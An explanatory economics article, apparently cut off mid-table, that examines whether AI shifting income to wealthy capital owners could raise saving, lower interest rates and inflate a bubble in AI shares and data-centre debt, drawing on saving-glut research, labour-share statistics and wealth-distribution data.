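# Could AI-Driven Wealth Concentration Inflate a Bubble in AI Assets?

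## The claim and the economics behind it

One explanation for the high prices of AI companies is that AI shifts income toward rich households, which invest some of it in those companies. Software that does the work of employees moves money from wage earners to business owners. Those owners tend to be rich, and rich households usually save a larger part of each extra dollar than other households do. Companies that build AI are an obvious place to invest these savings. If enough money arrives, prices can climb to a level that only continued optimism supports, and they can then fall if investors become less optimistic.

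Economists have worked on the parts of this story for two decades, mostly without AI in mind. Written out as a chain, it has five links:

1. AI raises capital income, which is income from owning things (profits, dividends, interest and rent) as opposed to pay for work. The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, falls.
2. The owners who receive this income save more of it than workers would have saved.
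3. The extra saving lowers interest rates.
4. The savings go into AI shares and into loans for data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.
5. The resulting prices and debts are fragile. They rest on optimism, and a loss of confidence can cause a crash.

Any one of these can be true even if the ones before and after it are false. AI could displace many workers and still earn its owners little, if competition made it a cheap commodity and customers received the gains. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) calls this outcome a "profitability bust", in which investors lose money while the wider economy continues to benefit. Owners could also spend their gains instead of saving them. Even if they saved, interest rates could rise because companies building data centres wanted to borrow more than the owners wanted to lend. The savings could go into houses or government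 bonds instead of AI assets. Prices could also be high and stay high.

The links can also occur in a different order. In Caballero's (2026) *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the fullest theoretical treatment of the subject, optimism comes first. High share prices set off construction of AI capital, which, once finished, shifts income towards owners who save. AI shares could also soar on enthusiasm alone and then crash, with no change in how income is distributed. So a rise in interest rates would be evidence against link 3 but would not show that AI shares are fairly priced, and a crash would not prove that inequality had caused it.

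### Interest rates and saving

An interest rate is what savers earn and borrowers pay. The Richmond Fed (2024) describes it as the price of some goods today against some goods tomorrow. A lender who earns 5% in a year when prices rise by 3% can buy only about 2% more at the end of it. That 2% is the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, and it is the one that matters for the chain.

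The natural rate, often written r* and pronounced "r-star", is the real interest rate at which desired saving equals desired investment, with the economy at full employment and inflation stable. Investment here means building new things such as factories, houses and data centres, not buying shares from someone else. The concept goes back to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, according to Equitable Growth's *Determining the natural rate of interest*.

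If people want to save more at any given interest rate, lenders have more money than there are projects worth funding at the old rate, so they accept a lower one. Cheaper borrowing makes some marginal projects worthwhile and a few savers choose to spend instead, so the rate settles at a lower level. A saving glut is a rise in desired saving large enough to lower the natural rate in this way. New investment opportunities push the rate up by adding borrowers. AI plausibly adds both savers and borrowers, but not necessarily at the same time, so the years of construction and the years afterwards have to be considered separately.

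No one can observe the natural rate, so central banks have to judge whether the short-term rates they set are above or below it. According to Brookings' *What is the neutral rate of interest?*, one widely cited estimate put the US natural rate at about 0.6% in the second quarter of 2023, about 3.4 percentage points lower than in 1972. Federal Reserve officials disagreed about the rate. Their median long-run projection that September was 0.5%, but five of the 17 appeared to think it was 1% or higher. John Williams, president of the New York Fed and one of the economists behind the 0.6% estimate, has called the natural rate "a fuzzy blur". If AI changed it by a few tenths of a point, the effect would be hard to detect.

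Saving is the income that people, companies and governments do not consume in a given year, while wealth is the market value of what people own at one moment. Wealth can rise without any new saving. If the price of a founder's shares doubles, she is far richer on paper, but her saving for the year is unchanged. To spend the gain, she must sell shares to someone who gives up money for them, so the economy as a whole has no more to consume or invest. Caballero derives the same result in a model where capital gains raise both wealth and measured returns but free no resources for consumption. A rise in stock-market value therefore does not by itself provide the saving needed to build data centres.

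Companies also save when they keep profits instead of paying them out, so a large cloud company that builds a data centre from its own profits is both saving and investing.

### Shares, debt and bubbles

A share is a claim on whatever a company has left after it has paid everyone else, while a loan or a bond is a promise of fixed payments. If a data centre earns half of what its backers expected, its shareholders may lose most of their money without any breach of contract. But a borrower who cannot pay the interest defaults, and the loss spreads to the lender. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, recounts the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's finding that in many past crises, banks and other lenders lost money when an asset fell in price, then cut credit to producers and consumers who had nothing to do with it. So how investors finance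 AI, through shares or debt, matters as much as the price they put on it.

The fundamental value of an asset is what its expected future payouts are worth today, which depends on both the payouts and the interest rate. A risk-free asset that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100 when investors can earn 5% elsewhere, and $250 when they can earn only 2%. So if saving by AI's owners did lower long-term interest rates, some rise in share prices would be justified.

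Most economists define a bubble as a price above fundamental value. Kindleberger instead meant a rapid rise that cannot last and ends in collapse, and much talk of an "AI bubble" follows him. Often, a price fits only one of these definitions. *Why Bubbles Occur* reviews work by Greenwood and colleagues (2019), who searched American stock data from 1928 to 2012 for industries whose shares had returned more than 100% in two years, both outright and after subtracting the market's return. They found 40. In 21 of these, the price fell by at least 40% within the next two years. In the other 19, it kept rising, with an average return of 46% over two years. A steep rise is a warning, but in this sample a crash followed within two years about half the time.

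*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) draws on the economist Joseph Stiglitz to explain why people would pay more for an asset than its payouts are worth. The price is high today because buyers expect it to be higher tomorrow, and a buyer who plans to sell need not care about the payouts.

A large drawback of the strict definition is that fundamental value is usually unknown. Valuing a house means guessing its rent in 50 years, and valuing an AI company means guessing the future profits of an industry that barely existed in 2022. When a share looks too expensive, either the market or the analyst's forecast may be wrong, and you can't tell which from the price alone.

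### From the global saving glut to AI

Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, popularised the idea of a global saving glut in a speech on 10 March 2005. *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit* (Bernanke, 2005) argued that increased saving abroad helped explain why the United States was borrowing from other countries at a rate of $635 billion a year, up from $120 billion in 1996, while long-term real interest rates remained low. The usual explanation for the borrowing was that Americans saved too little. Rich countries with ageing populations were saving for retirement. After a run of financial crises, governments in East Asia and Latin America had switched from borrowing to building up reserves, and oil exporters were earning more as prices rose. Between 1996 and 2003, developing countries together went from a current account deficit of $88 billion to a surplus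 of $205 billion.

By a glut, Bernanke meant that people wanted to save more at any given interest rate, not that money was sitting idle. Across the world as a whole, actual saving equals actual investment, because someone has to pay for every new building. The evidence that people want to save more is therefore a low interest rate.

Bernanke's account of where the money went is closely relevant to AI. Until early 2000 it flowed into American shares, drawn by new technology and rising productivity, while companies invested heavily. Share prices then fell and investment weakened, but desired saving stayed strong. Bernanke argues that the saving began to act mainly through low real interest rates only after this, and its effect moved into housing. Americans grew richer and saved less. By 2004 household wealth had recovered to 5.4 times income, compared with a long-run average of 4.8, while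 gross national saving had dropped from 18% of GDP in 1985 to under 14%, partly because of the federal deficit. Low interest rates did not raise asset prices everywhere. Wealth relative to income rose by 27% in the United Kingdom from 1996 but stayed flat in Germany and Japan, where interest rates were also very low.

Bernanke warned that a disorderly adjustment was possible but saw no fundamental reason why the process should not go smoothly. He did not claim that house prices were a bubble. The housing crash that helped cause the Great Recession came a few years later.

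Mian, Straub and Sufi later looked for a saving glut inside the United States. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, they used tax records from 1963 to 2019 to trace saving through the financial system and found that saving by the top 1% had grown to a scale comparable with Bernanke's global glut. That money financed much of the growth in middle-class borrowing before 2008 and in federal debt afterwards, so the savings of the rich do not necessarily go into fashionable stocks. In Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Straub said he saw asset prices rising without the increase in household debt that had preceded the housing crash, and he did not expect a financial crisis soon.

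MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2025) extended the argument to AI in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, first released publicly on 19 December 2025. The paper adapts a model that he and his colleagues published in 2006, in which growing wealth raises saving, saving lowers interest rates, and low rates end up justifying the high share prices that started the process. AI suits the model because it moves income to owners who save. In the paper's first version, interest rates fall while the boom is still under way.

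In the July 2026 revision, investment demand instead pushes the real rate up during construction, and the rate ends lower only after the new capital is in place. This matters for the whole chain because, in the leading theoretical model, the boom is now inflated by investors' mistaken belief in an extra return rather than by low interest rates. The saving of the rich matters later, when it helps determine whether the economy can keep the capital it has built.

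### Three questions inside one word

Caballero's first answer to whether AI is a bubble was "both yes and no". In the revision, he splits the question into three: whether the technology is productive, whether peak valuations last, and whether the capital financed by those valuations remains.

Even if the technology succeeds, the other two questions remain open. Search, online shopping and cloud computing became central to the economy, but Wang and Chen point out that investors in the late 1990s paid far more for many internet companies than their eventual cash flows justified. Whether prices are justified can also differ from one part of the industry to another. Wang and Chen find solid earnings behind the leading chip makers and much weaker support for application start-ups with thin profits, so it may be a mistake to call AI as a whole over- or underpriced.

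Prices can also fall without undoing the construction. Caballero opens his paper by citing John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that the building of 1925 to 1929 had greatly enriched the world, though some of it was ill-judged. In Caballero's model, if investors lose faith after enough AI capital is in place, share prices drop but the capital and higher wages remain. If they lose faith before then, the economy slides back to where it started.

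The capital that remains does not always stay useful, however. EconoFact distinguishes a financial bubble from overbuilding in the real economy, where firms race to build more capacity than anyone needs for the time being. It treats the canals of the early nineteenth century as a worse case, because railways made them redundant even though they worked, and suggests that a newer technology could do the same to today's language models. For data centres, part of the risk is that equipment ages, and Wang and Chen list uncertainty about how long it will stay useful among the hazards for developers.

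## How AI moves income to capital owners, and who they are

### From a wage to a return on capital

Economists who study automation usually look at tasks, not whole jobs. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm can assign to people or to capital, meaning equipment, buildings and software. Automation happens when capital becomes able to do a task that previously needed a person. The firm then pays for capital instead of wages for that task. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect.

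Suppose an office charges $100 to process a batch of insurance claims. It pays staff $30 to read the documents and $30 to talk to claimants, and the remaining $40 goes to the owners. Software then becomes available to read the documents, using $10 worth of computing equipment per batch. The office saves $20, and who keeps that saving depends on competition.

| | Before the software | Software, no competitors | Software, many competitors |
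|---|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Wages | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Owners of the computing equipment | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Owners of the office | $40 | $60 | $40 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% | 37.5% |

The labour share falls in both cases, as it always does with automation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework. But capital income rises by $30 per batch if the office has no competitors and by only $10 if it has many. The dollar amount matters more than the labour share for whether a bubble forms, because owners can save only what they receive. Even in the $10 case, owners must spend some of the money replacing computers as they wear out.

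Competition also affects how much of the saving the software company keeps. A single supplier could charge almost $30 per batch, and its shareholders would take nearly the whole saving. If several companies sold equally good models, the price would fall towards the cost of running them, and investors would face the "profitability bust" that EconoFact describes.

### When workers gain instead

Customers who save $20 on their claims will spend it on something else, and some of that spending pays wages. Whether this makes up for the lost work depends on the size of the saving. Software that is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces removes a wage and frees up little money to spend elsewhere.

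New tasks can also bring work back. Someone may have to check the software's decisions, or handle appeals from claimants who think it misread their documents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and in their framework it always raises the labour share. Using US industry data, they estimated that displacement had sped up over the three decades before their study, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened. Productivity growth had also slowed, and all of this happened before generative AI.

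New tasks help workers only if people do them better than machines, relative to cost. That was a safe assumption for a loom or a welding robot, which could do only one thing. A general-purpose AI system might learn to check claims decisions soon after that job appeared. How often this happens is probably the most important unknown in this account, and data from earlier waves of automation can't settle it.

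Finally, wages can rise because each remaining worker has more equipment to work with. In the standard textbook model, automation at first raises the return on capital. People respond by saving more, and firms install more equipment until the return falls back to its original level. In the long run, the productivity gains raise wages instead.

### Why automation might raise returns for good

The textbook result depends on savers supplying as much capital as firms want at an unchanged return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, replace this with a model in which fortunes don't last. Each year, every household has some chance of losing all its wealth, for instance because an heir spends it. This limits how much capital households build up, so the return has to stay permanently higher when automation increases the demand for capital. In the model's long run:

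*r* − *ρ* = *p* × *σ* × *α*

Here *r* is the return on wealth, and *ρ* is the discount rate, which measures how strongly households prefer spending now to spending later. *p* is the chance of losing a fortune in a given year, and *σ* is higher when households are less willing to move their spending from one year to another. *α* is the net capital share, the fraction of income that goes to capital after replacing worn-out equipment. Automation raises *α*. For example, if *p* is 4% and *σ* is 2, an increase in the net capital share from 20% to 30% lifts the return from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points above the discount rate.

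Higher returns also make the top of the wealth distribution more unequal. Between losses, a household's wealth grows at (*r* − *ρ*)/*σ* a year, which equals *p* × *α* by the formula. Growth creates large fortunes and losses end them at the rate *p*, so the number of very large fortunes depends on the growth rate divided by *p*, which is *α*. In *Uneven Growth*, the ownership of capital itself becomes more concentrated, whereas the more familiar argument is that a higher capital share increases inequality because the rich own most of the capital.

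To see how much this could explain, Moll and colleagues simulated the automation of routine jobs since 1980. In the simulation, their measure of income inequality at the top rose from 0.54 to 0.65, an increase about 75% as large as the one Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimated from American data. With incomes distributed this way, the share of the top 1%'s income going to its richest tenth would rise from about 35% to about 45%.

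However, the simulation assumes that automation caused the entire fall in the labour share. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which builds on the same theory, cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share came from housing and from markups, the gap between what firms charge and what their products cost. If he is right, the simulation wrongly counts income that went to landlords and to companies with little competition as an effect of automation.

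*Uneven Growth* supports the first link of the chain, from automation to capital income, better than the next two. Households in the model don't save a larger share of their income just because they are rich, so inequality has no effect on total saving. In a version with both risky and safe assets, automation widens the gap between their returns, but the safe rate can rise or fall. The data since 1980 fit a widening gap. Treasury rates fell, while Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' overall wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points.

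### How much of the falling labour share is due to AI

The US labour share is the lowest on record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.7% for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, in a series that begins in 1947. Employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income earned in the country, a broader measure, fell to 49.6% in the same quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) says 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

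Most of the decline came before AI could have had much to do with it. The Bureau's measure stood at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information (2026). Fortune's *U.S. workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947* gives an average of 55.6% for the 2020s up to late 2025. The drop to that average makes up about three-quarters of the fall since 2000, and ChatGPT did not appear until the end of 2022. If AI had caused all of the rest, it would account for roughly a quarter of the total. The usual explanations for the longer decline include weaker unions and globalisation, which GDN Online mentions, and the earlier automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo measured.

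AI could still explain some of the recent drop. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.4% while hourly pay after inflation grew by 0.7%. Scheid (2026) credits AI with part of the rise in productivity, but Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as only one possible explanation, alongside general efficiency gains and a better match between workers and jobs.

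Inflation is another possible cause of the fall in the labour share. When prices jump, wages often take time to catch up, and profits rise in the meantime. In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay after inflation fell at an annual rate of 3.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and the labour share dropped from 53.7% to 52.8%. By the third quarter, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations were 18.7% higher than a year earlier, while labour costs per unit were 0.8% lower. Companies had evidently raised prices faster than their costs rose, but these figures don't show whether AI made that possible. If wages catch up, some of the fall in the labour share will reverse.

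AI may also lower the labour share before it replaces any workers. Companies building data centres spend heavily on chips, which chip designers sell at wide profit margins. Those profits are capital income even if the data centres never automate any jobs. They will last only as long as the construction does, whereas *Uneven Growth* describes a permanent rise in returns.

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. The Bureau's revisions can change its estimates by a few tenths of a point. Scheid's figure in June 2026 was 54.1%, but the Bureau later put the first quarter at 53.7%. The labour share also doesn't account for equipment wearing out, because it compares wages with total output, including the part that firms must spend on replacing old machines. AI chips last only a few years, so a growing part of what looks like capital income may only cover the cost of replacing them.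 Stock awards have the opposite effect, because when an engineer at an AI company receives shares, the national accounts generally record their value as pay, even though she ends up owning capital.

### Who owns the shares

A lower labour share doesn't necessarily make households more unequal. If every American family owned the same number of shares, profits would be split equally, and families would mostly receive as profits what they had earned as wages. Wealth can also become more concentrated without any shift in income when share prices rise, because some people own many more shares than others. For AI to inflate a bubble through wealth concentration, capital income has to rise and go to a fairly small group of people who save a lot of it.

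American share ownership is very concentrated. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, the official estimates of how wealth is divided among households. In the second quarter of 2026, the top 1% held 32.5% of household wealth, the highest level since the series began in 1989. The next 9% held 36.4%, which brings the top 10% to nearly 69%, and the bottom half held 2.3%. Share ownership is more unequal than wealth overall, with the top 1% owning about 51% of corporate shares and mutual funds. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top 10% own 88% of shares held outside retirement accounts.

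As with the labour share, most of this predates AI. In 1989 the bottom half already held only 3.5% of wealth. Well before the current boom, Equitable Growth found that the wealth of the top 1% had grown by almost 300% since 1989, while that of the bottom half had not grown at all. The top 1%'s share rose from 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.7% a year later, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026), and has since reached 32.5%. That is a gain of 1.7 percentage points in less than two years, during which technology companies drove much of the stock market's rise.

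The gains were larger at the very top. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1% rose from $13.4 trillion at the end of 2019 to nearly $28 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%. The average household in the top 0.1% now has 7.7 times as much wealth as the average household in the rest of the top 1%, up from 6.2 times in 2019. That ratio also rose before the financial crisis, from about 5 in 2003 to 6.3 in 2007. More than half of the assets of the top 0.1% are shares and mutual funds, while the rest of the top 1% own more property. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the current split looked more like the result of specific recent shocks than a deep structural change.

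Share prices can change these figures a lot in three months. The top 0.1% held shares worth $13.3 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, slightly less than at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). By the second quarter their shares were worth $16.2 trillion. Total household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion that quarter, and *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (Megaw, 2026) attributes $10.7 trillion of that to shares. The labour share fell by 0.9 percentage points in the same quarter, which would move roughly $200 billion a year from workers to owners. The $10.7 trillion rise in share values was about fifty times that extra annual income. Investors may have expected much larger profits later.

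None of these figures show who owns AI companies specifically. The Fed combines quarterly totals for the whole country with a household survey that it runs every three years, as its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains. Zwick pointed out that this method assumes every group owns the same mix of shares. The richest households probably own more AI shares than other investors, since they include founders and early employees, and the Fed's estimates would miss that difference. The totals include stakes in unlisted companies, but the Fed has to estimate their value without a daily market price.

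When the chip designer Nvidia first reached a market value of $5 trillion in October 2025, its co-founder Jensen Huang owned about 3.5% of it, a stake worth about $175 billion. In the same month, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The employees received cash, which came from the buyers' savings.

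### Owners who are not rich households

Institutions own much of the AI industry. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company and OpenAI's non-profit foundation owned about 26%. Investors in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round included the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Norway's sovereign fund owns about 1.5% of the average listed company worldwide, so it has a stake in most large listed AI companies.

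Pension wealth is spread much more evenly than shares. The Federal Reserve estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 the top 1% held only about 6.6% of claims on defined-benefit plans, in which the employer promises a fixed pension. In defined-contribution plans, where workers build up their own accounts, it estimates that households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles hold 10.6%.

These owners save different shares of a gain. If AI shares raise the value of a defined-benefit pension fund, the members' pensions usually stay the same and the employer can pay less into the fund, which offsets some of the gain. A worker with her own retirement account might retire earlier or save less. Norway's government, by contrast, aims to spend only about 3% of its fund's value each year, so nearly all of an unexpected gain stays invested. Profits that go to foreign owners are not part of American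 income. These owners may lend the money back to the United States, as governments building up reserves did in Bernanke's account of the global saving glut. This would still add to saving, but the saving would not come from rich American households, and a measure of American inequality would not capture it.

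## Do richer owners save enough to lower interest rates?

If AI moves $100 from a worker who would have saved $10 of it to an owner who saves $40, desired saving rises by $30. If the owner also saves only $10, desired saving does not change. The effect on interest rates therefore depends on the gap between the two saving rates. Economists have measured that gap many times but still disagree about how to treat shares, the asset that rich people mostly own.

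### How much more the rich save

Mian, Straub and Sufi estimate in *What Explains the Decline in r∗?* that the top tenth of American households by income saved about 21% of their pre-tax income, while the next 40% saved 8% and the bottom half saved about 1%. The estimates come from household surveys from 1953 to 2019. They ranked each household only against others whose heads were born in the same ten-year period, so the gap does not arise because high earners tend to be middle-aged.

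The saving rate keeps rising within the top tenth. An older study by Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, whose figures appear in Sufi's lecture slides, put it at 17% for households between the 60th and 80th percentiles of income, 37% for the top 5% and 51% for the top 1%.

A household may have a high saving rate in one year only because its income is temporarily high. A consultant who receives an unusually large bonus will save most of it to spend later, so that year she looks like a rich household that saves a lot. Many standard models explain the whole gap in saving rates between rich and poor households this way. They assume that people spend the same fraction of their lifetime income whether they are rich or poor, so moving income permanently from poor to rich households leaves total saving unchanged.

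Straub (2019), in *Consumption, Savings, and the Distribution of Permanent Income*, tested the assumption that spending rises in proportion to lifetime income, using an American survey that follows the same households for years, and found that spending rises by less. Tao Wang (2021), in *Consumption, Saving, and the Distribution of the Permanent Income*, a discussion of Straub's paper, gives the estimate as an elasticity of about 0.7, so a household with 10% more lifetime income spends about 7% more. At that elasticity, if a household earning $100,000 a year spends $90,000, a household with ten times the income would spend about $450,000 and save 55%. This extrapolates a long way from the estimate, since such surveys include few very rich people and measure their spending badly.

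Norway's tax records avoid that problem because they cover everyone's income and assets. Mian and colleagues report that Fagereng, Holm, Moll and Natvik (2021) used these records and found that the bottom half of earners saved less than 5% of their income, while those at the very top saved more than 30%. The Norwegian study is better known for its results when people are ranked by wealth instead of income. If capital gains were left out, the saving rate was about the same for the wealthy as for everyone else. If capital gains were counted as saved income, the rate rose steeply with wealth. The wealthy kept assets that had gone up in price, which Fagereng and his co-authors call "saving by holding".

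When owners save by holding assets that rise in price, their gain is only on paper and cannot pay for a data centre. If AI fortunes grow mainly in this way, the supply of savings could rise far less than wealth does.

### Profits that companies keep

Part of a capital gain is real saving, however. Suppose a company earns $100 million and leaves it in the bank. Its shares should be worth about $100 million more. The shareholders see a capital gain, but the company has set aside actual income for them, and the bank can lend it to someone else. Excluding all capital gains therefore understates saving, but including them all counts price increases driven only by investor enthusiasm as saving.

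Richer owners save large amounts. *The Anatomy of the Global Saving Glut*, by Bauluz, Novokmet and Schularick, finds that the richest tenth's share of household saving in the United States, Europe and China has risen by 60% since the 1980s. The main cause was the growth of corporate saving, which counts as saving by the rich households that ultimately own the companies.

The saving rate of AI's owners depends partly on company decisions. If a company keeps an extra dollar of profit, the whole dollar is saved, at least until shareholders respond by selling shares and spending the money. The effect on interest rates depends just as much on how the company uses the dollar. If it builds a data centre, investment rises by as much as saving, so there is no downward pressure on interest rates. If it buys government bonds or leaves the money on deposit, it adds to the funds available to other borrowers.

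### The saving glut of the rich

The best-known estimate of saving at the top comes from *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, also by Mian, Straub and Sufi. The 2021 version used two methods. One takes a group's income, adds government transfers, and subtracts taxes and spending. Spending is the hardest of these to estimate. The three economists took the top 1%'s share of total spending from a Federal Reserve survey that covers rich households well but asks only about spending on food, housing and vehicles, which gave 6.6% for 2010. For other years, they assumed that the top 1% spent a constant fraction of their income. If the rich spend a smaller fraction as they get richer, as Straub's results suggest, the method understates how much their saving grew.

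The other method estimates saving as the growth in wealth minus the part that came from rising prices. For shares, Mian, Straub and Sufi wanted to remove pure price rises but still count retained profits as saving, so they chose the rate of price rise that made all households' saving add up to the total in the national accounts. This rate was 2.3 percentage points a year lower than the usual measure of capital gains, as one would expect if companies had been saving on their shareholders' behalf.

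For 2008 to 2016, the income method puts saving by the top 1% at 8.5% of national income, and the wealth method puts it at 5.0%. The two methods are much closer on the change since 1963 to 1982, with a rise of 3.2 percentage points by the income method and 2.4 by the wealth method. A version using income figures from the US Congressional Budget Office falls in between. The rise is usually summarized as 3% of national income a year. From 1983 to 2016, the extra saving added up to almost a full year's national income.

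This money went to other households and to the government, not to companies to build things. Net domestic investment, which is new construction and equipment minus wear and tear, fell from 11.4% of national income in the earlier period to 4.6% after 2008. The wealth method puts the saving of the bottom 90% at 4.6% of national income before 1983, minus 1.7% between 1998 and 2007, when they were borrowing heavily against their houses, and close to zero after the crash. Government borrowing then rose to 8.6% of national income, from 3.0% in the earlier period.

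Mian, Straub and Sufi traced rich households' financial assets through each layer of the financial system to find the final borrower. A rich household might own a money-market fund, for example, and the fund might own bonds backed by homeowners' mortgage payments. Shareholders also lend indirectly, because companies have greatly increased their bank deposits and money-market holdings since the mid-1990s. The economists found that claims on household and government debt made up almost two-thirds of the rise in the top 1%'s purchases of financial assets. The top 1% financed about half of the increase in that borrowing, and foreigners financed the other half.

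They also compared American states, to check that the extra saving was linked to inequality rather than to a simultaneous nationwide change. Saving at the top rose more in states where top incomes had pulled further ahead, even after adjusting for differences in age, industry and financial deregulation. The conclusion held in a revision posted in February 2026, which extends the tax records to 2019.

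### Did the extra saving lower interest rates?

Total saving in the United States fell over the same decades. In a commentary on *What Explains the Decline in r∗?*, Guvenen (2021) finds that national saving was 3.8 percentage points lower in 1995–2019 than in the 1970s, and personal saving was 6 points lower. He therefore doubts that "too much" saving in America can easily explain low interest rates.

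Mian and colleagues reply in effect that total saving is the wrong measure, because it can stay flat or fall while the rich's desire to save more pushes interest rates down. If the rich want to save more and companies do not want to invest more, someone else has to save less. Lower interest rates lead other people to do so by making loans cheaper and by raising house prices, which lets homeowners borrow more.

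The same figures also fit another explanation, in which inequality pushes rates up. The bottom half of households' saving rate fell from 2.6% of income to minus 6.8%. Guvenen argues that people whose pay stagnated may have borrowed to keep up their spending, and that rich households, who could have bought shares instead, would have asked for a higher interest rate before lending to them. He shows that even wages at the 95th percentile grew no faster than 1.5% a year from the late 1960s, roughly their earlier trend, while pay in the middle and at the bottom fell well behind. He therefore attributes the rise in wage inequality mostly to weak pay for the majority.

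Interest rates fell, which suggests that eagerness to lend had more effect than eagerness to borrow. But the population was also ageing and growth was slowing, and both could have lowered rates even if inequality had been raising them. The comparison between states does not help because it covers saving, not interest rates, which are much the same across the country.

In the models Guvenen describes, people borrow when they expect a fall in income to be temporary and borrow much less when they expect it to last. If they expect their income to fall further, they cut spending by more than the income they have lost and save the difference. Workers who lose their jobs to AI and expect to find similar ones would therefore borrow and temporarily push interest rates up, but those who expect AI to keep getting better at their jobs might save more and push rates down.

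He adds that capital crosses borders, so world saving matters more than American saving. World saving rose from about 21% of income in the 1980s to about 27% in 2019. This is much better evidence of a glut, but inequality has risen in only some countries, while populations were ageing almost everywhere.

Other economists trace the change to governments and central banks. Bianchi, Ceneri and colleagues argue in *Fiscal Policy and the Saving Glut of the Rich* (2026) that before the 1980s, the United States paid for much of its redistribution through inflation, which reduced the real value of debts. Afterwards it borrowed, promising to repay the debt from later taxes. High earners expected to pay most of those taxes, so they built up assets, including the government's own bonds. In their estimated model, this switch accounts for a significant part of the saving glut of the rich. If they are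 right, a new rise in inequality would produce less saving than the past suggests, unless governments also borrowed more.

Claudio Borio and three colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation that serves central banks, made the broadest challenge in *Why So Low for So Long?* (2017), which covers 19 countries back to 1870. They found that real interest rates were linked to the usual causes of saving and investment, such as growth and age structure, in data since the 1980s, but that these links mostly disappeared over the longer period. Lasting shifts in real rates lined up better with changes in monetary regime, such as the end of the gold standard or the adoption of inflation targets. Naked Capitalism's *Why the Rich Get Richer and Interest Rates Go Down* (2021) gives a more polemical version, in which central bankers share much of the blame for inequality. Low rates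 raise the price of assets that the rich already own, so inequality could partly be a result of low rates.

The long history weakens any theory based on four decades in which almost everything trended in one direction. But it is unclear how a central bank could hold real rates below their natural level for 40 years without causing high inflation, so most researchers still look for causes in saving and investment. Central banks and bond markets can move rates away from the natural rate for several years. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r∗?*, estimates that just before the pandemic, government bond yields had fallen further than the natural rate, and that perhaps half of their later jump was a correction.

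### Inequality, ageing and the other causes

Among economists who attribute low interest rates to saving, ageing is the main alternative explanation to inequality. Mian and colleagues compared the two. Between 1963–1982 and 1995–2019, the top tenth's share of income rose by 11.8 percentage points. At their earlier saving rate of 25%, this alone would have raised their saving by 3.0% of national income, and the actual rise was 3.3%. Saving rates differed much less by age than by income, with people aged 45 to 54 saving only about 6 percentage points more of their income than people under 35.

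The timing also fits inequality better than changes in the income share of the middle-aged. The natural rate fell steadily from 1980, and the top tenth's share of income rose steadily over roughly the same years. The share going to people aged 45 to 64 fell until the mid-1990s, rose until about 2010 and then fell again. In a simple comparison over time, the top tenth's share accounts for 74% of the variation in the natural rate, and the middle-aged share accounts for 4%. The 74% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two series that trend for 40 years will line up well, whether or not one causes the other.

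*The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) confirms the result on inequality but reverses the one on ageing. (Straub co-wrote both papers.) The 2025 paper measures the wealth people want to hold, not the amount they save in a year. A retired couple with $1 million who spend exactly their income save nothing, so a country with more such couples appears to save less. Yet each couple still wants to own $1 million of assets, which someone has to issue. As the number of older, wealthier households grows, so does demand for assets, and investors accept lower returns.

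In this framework, government debt, physical capital and the market value of future profits make up the supply of assets, and households and foreigners provide the demand. American assets earned an average real return of 4.2% in 2024, roughly 2 percentage points less than in the 1950s, while their value rose by around 300% of GDP, to 637%. Since asset values rose while returns fell, demand must have grown faster than supply. Auclert and colleagues calculate that at unchanged returns, demand would have grown by about 390% of GDP and supply by only 30%.

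They then estimate what each cause contributed and compare their results with earlier estimates by Rachel and Summers (2019), Eggertsson, Mehrotra and Robbins (2019), and Peruffo and Platzer (2024). The table shows each cause's effect on the natural rate in percentage points. The studies cover different periods and use somewhat different rates, and a dash means the study has no separate figure for that cause.

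| Cause | Auclert and colleagues, 1950–2024 | Rachel and Summers, 1971–2019 | Eggertsson and colleagues, 1970–2015 | Peruffo and Platzer, 1965–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | −0.92 | −0.54 | – | −0.96 |
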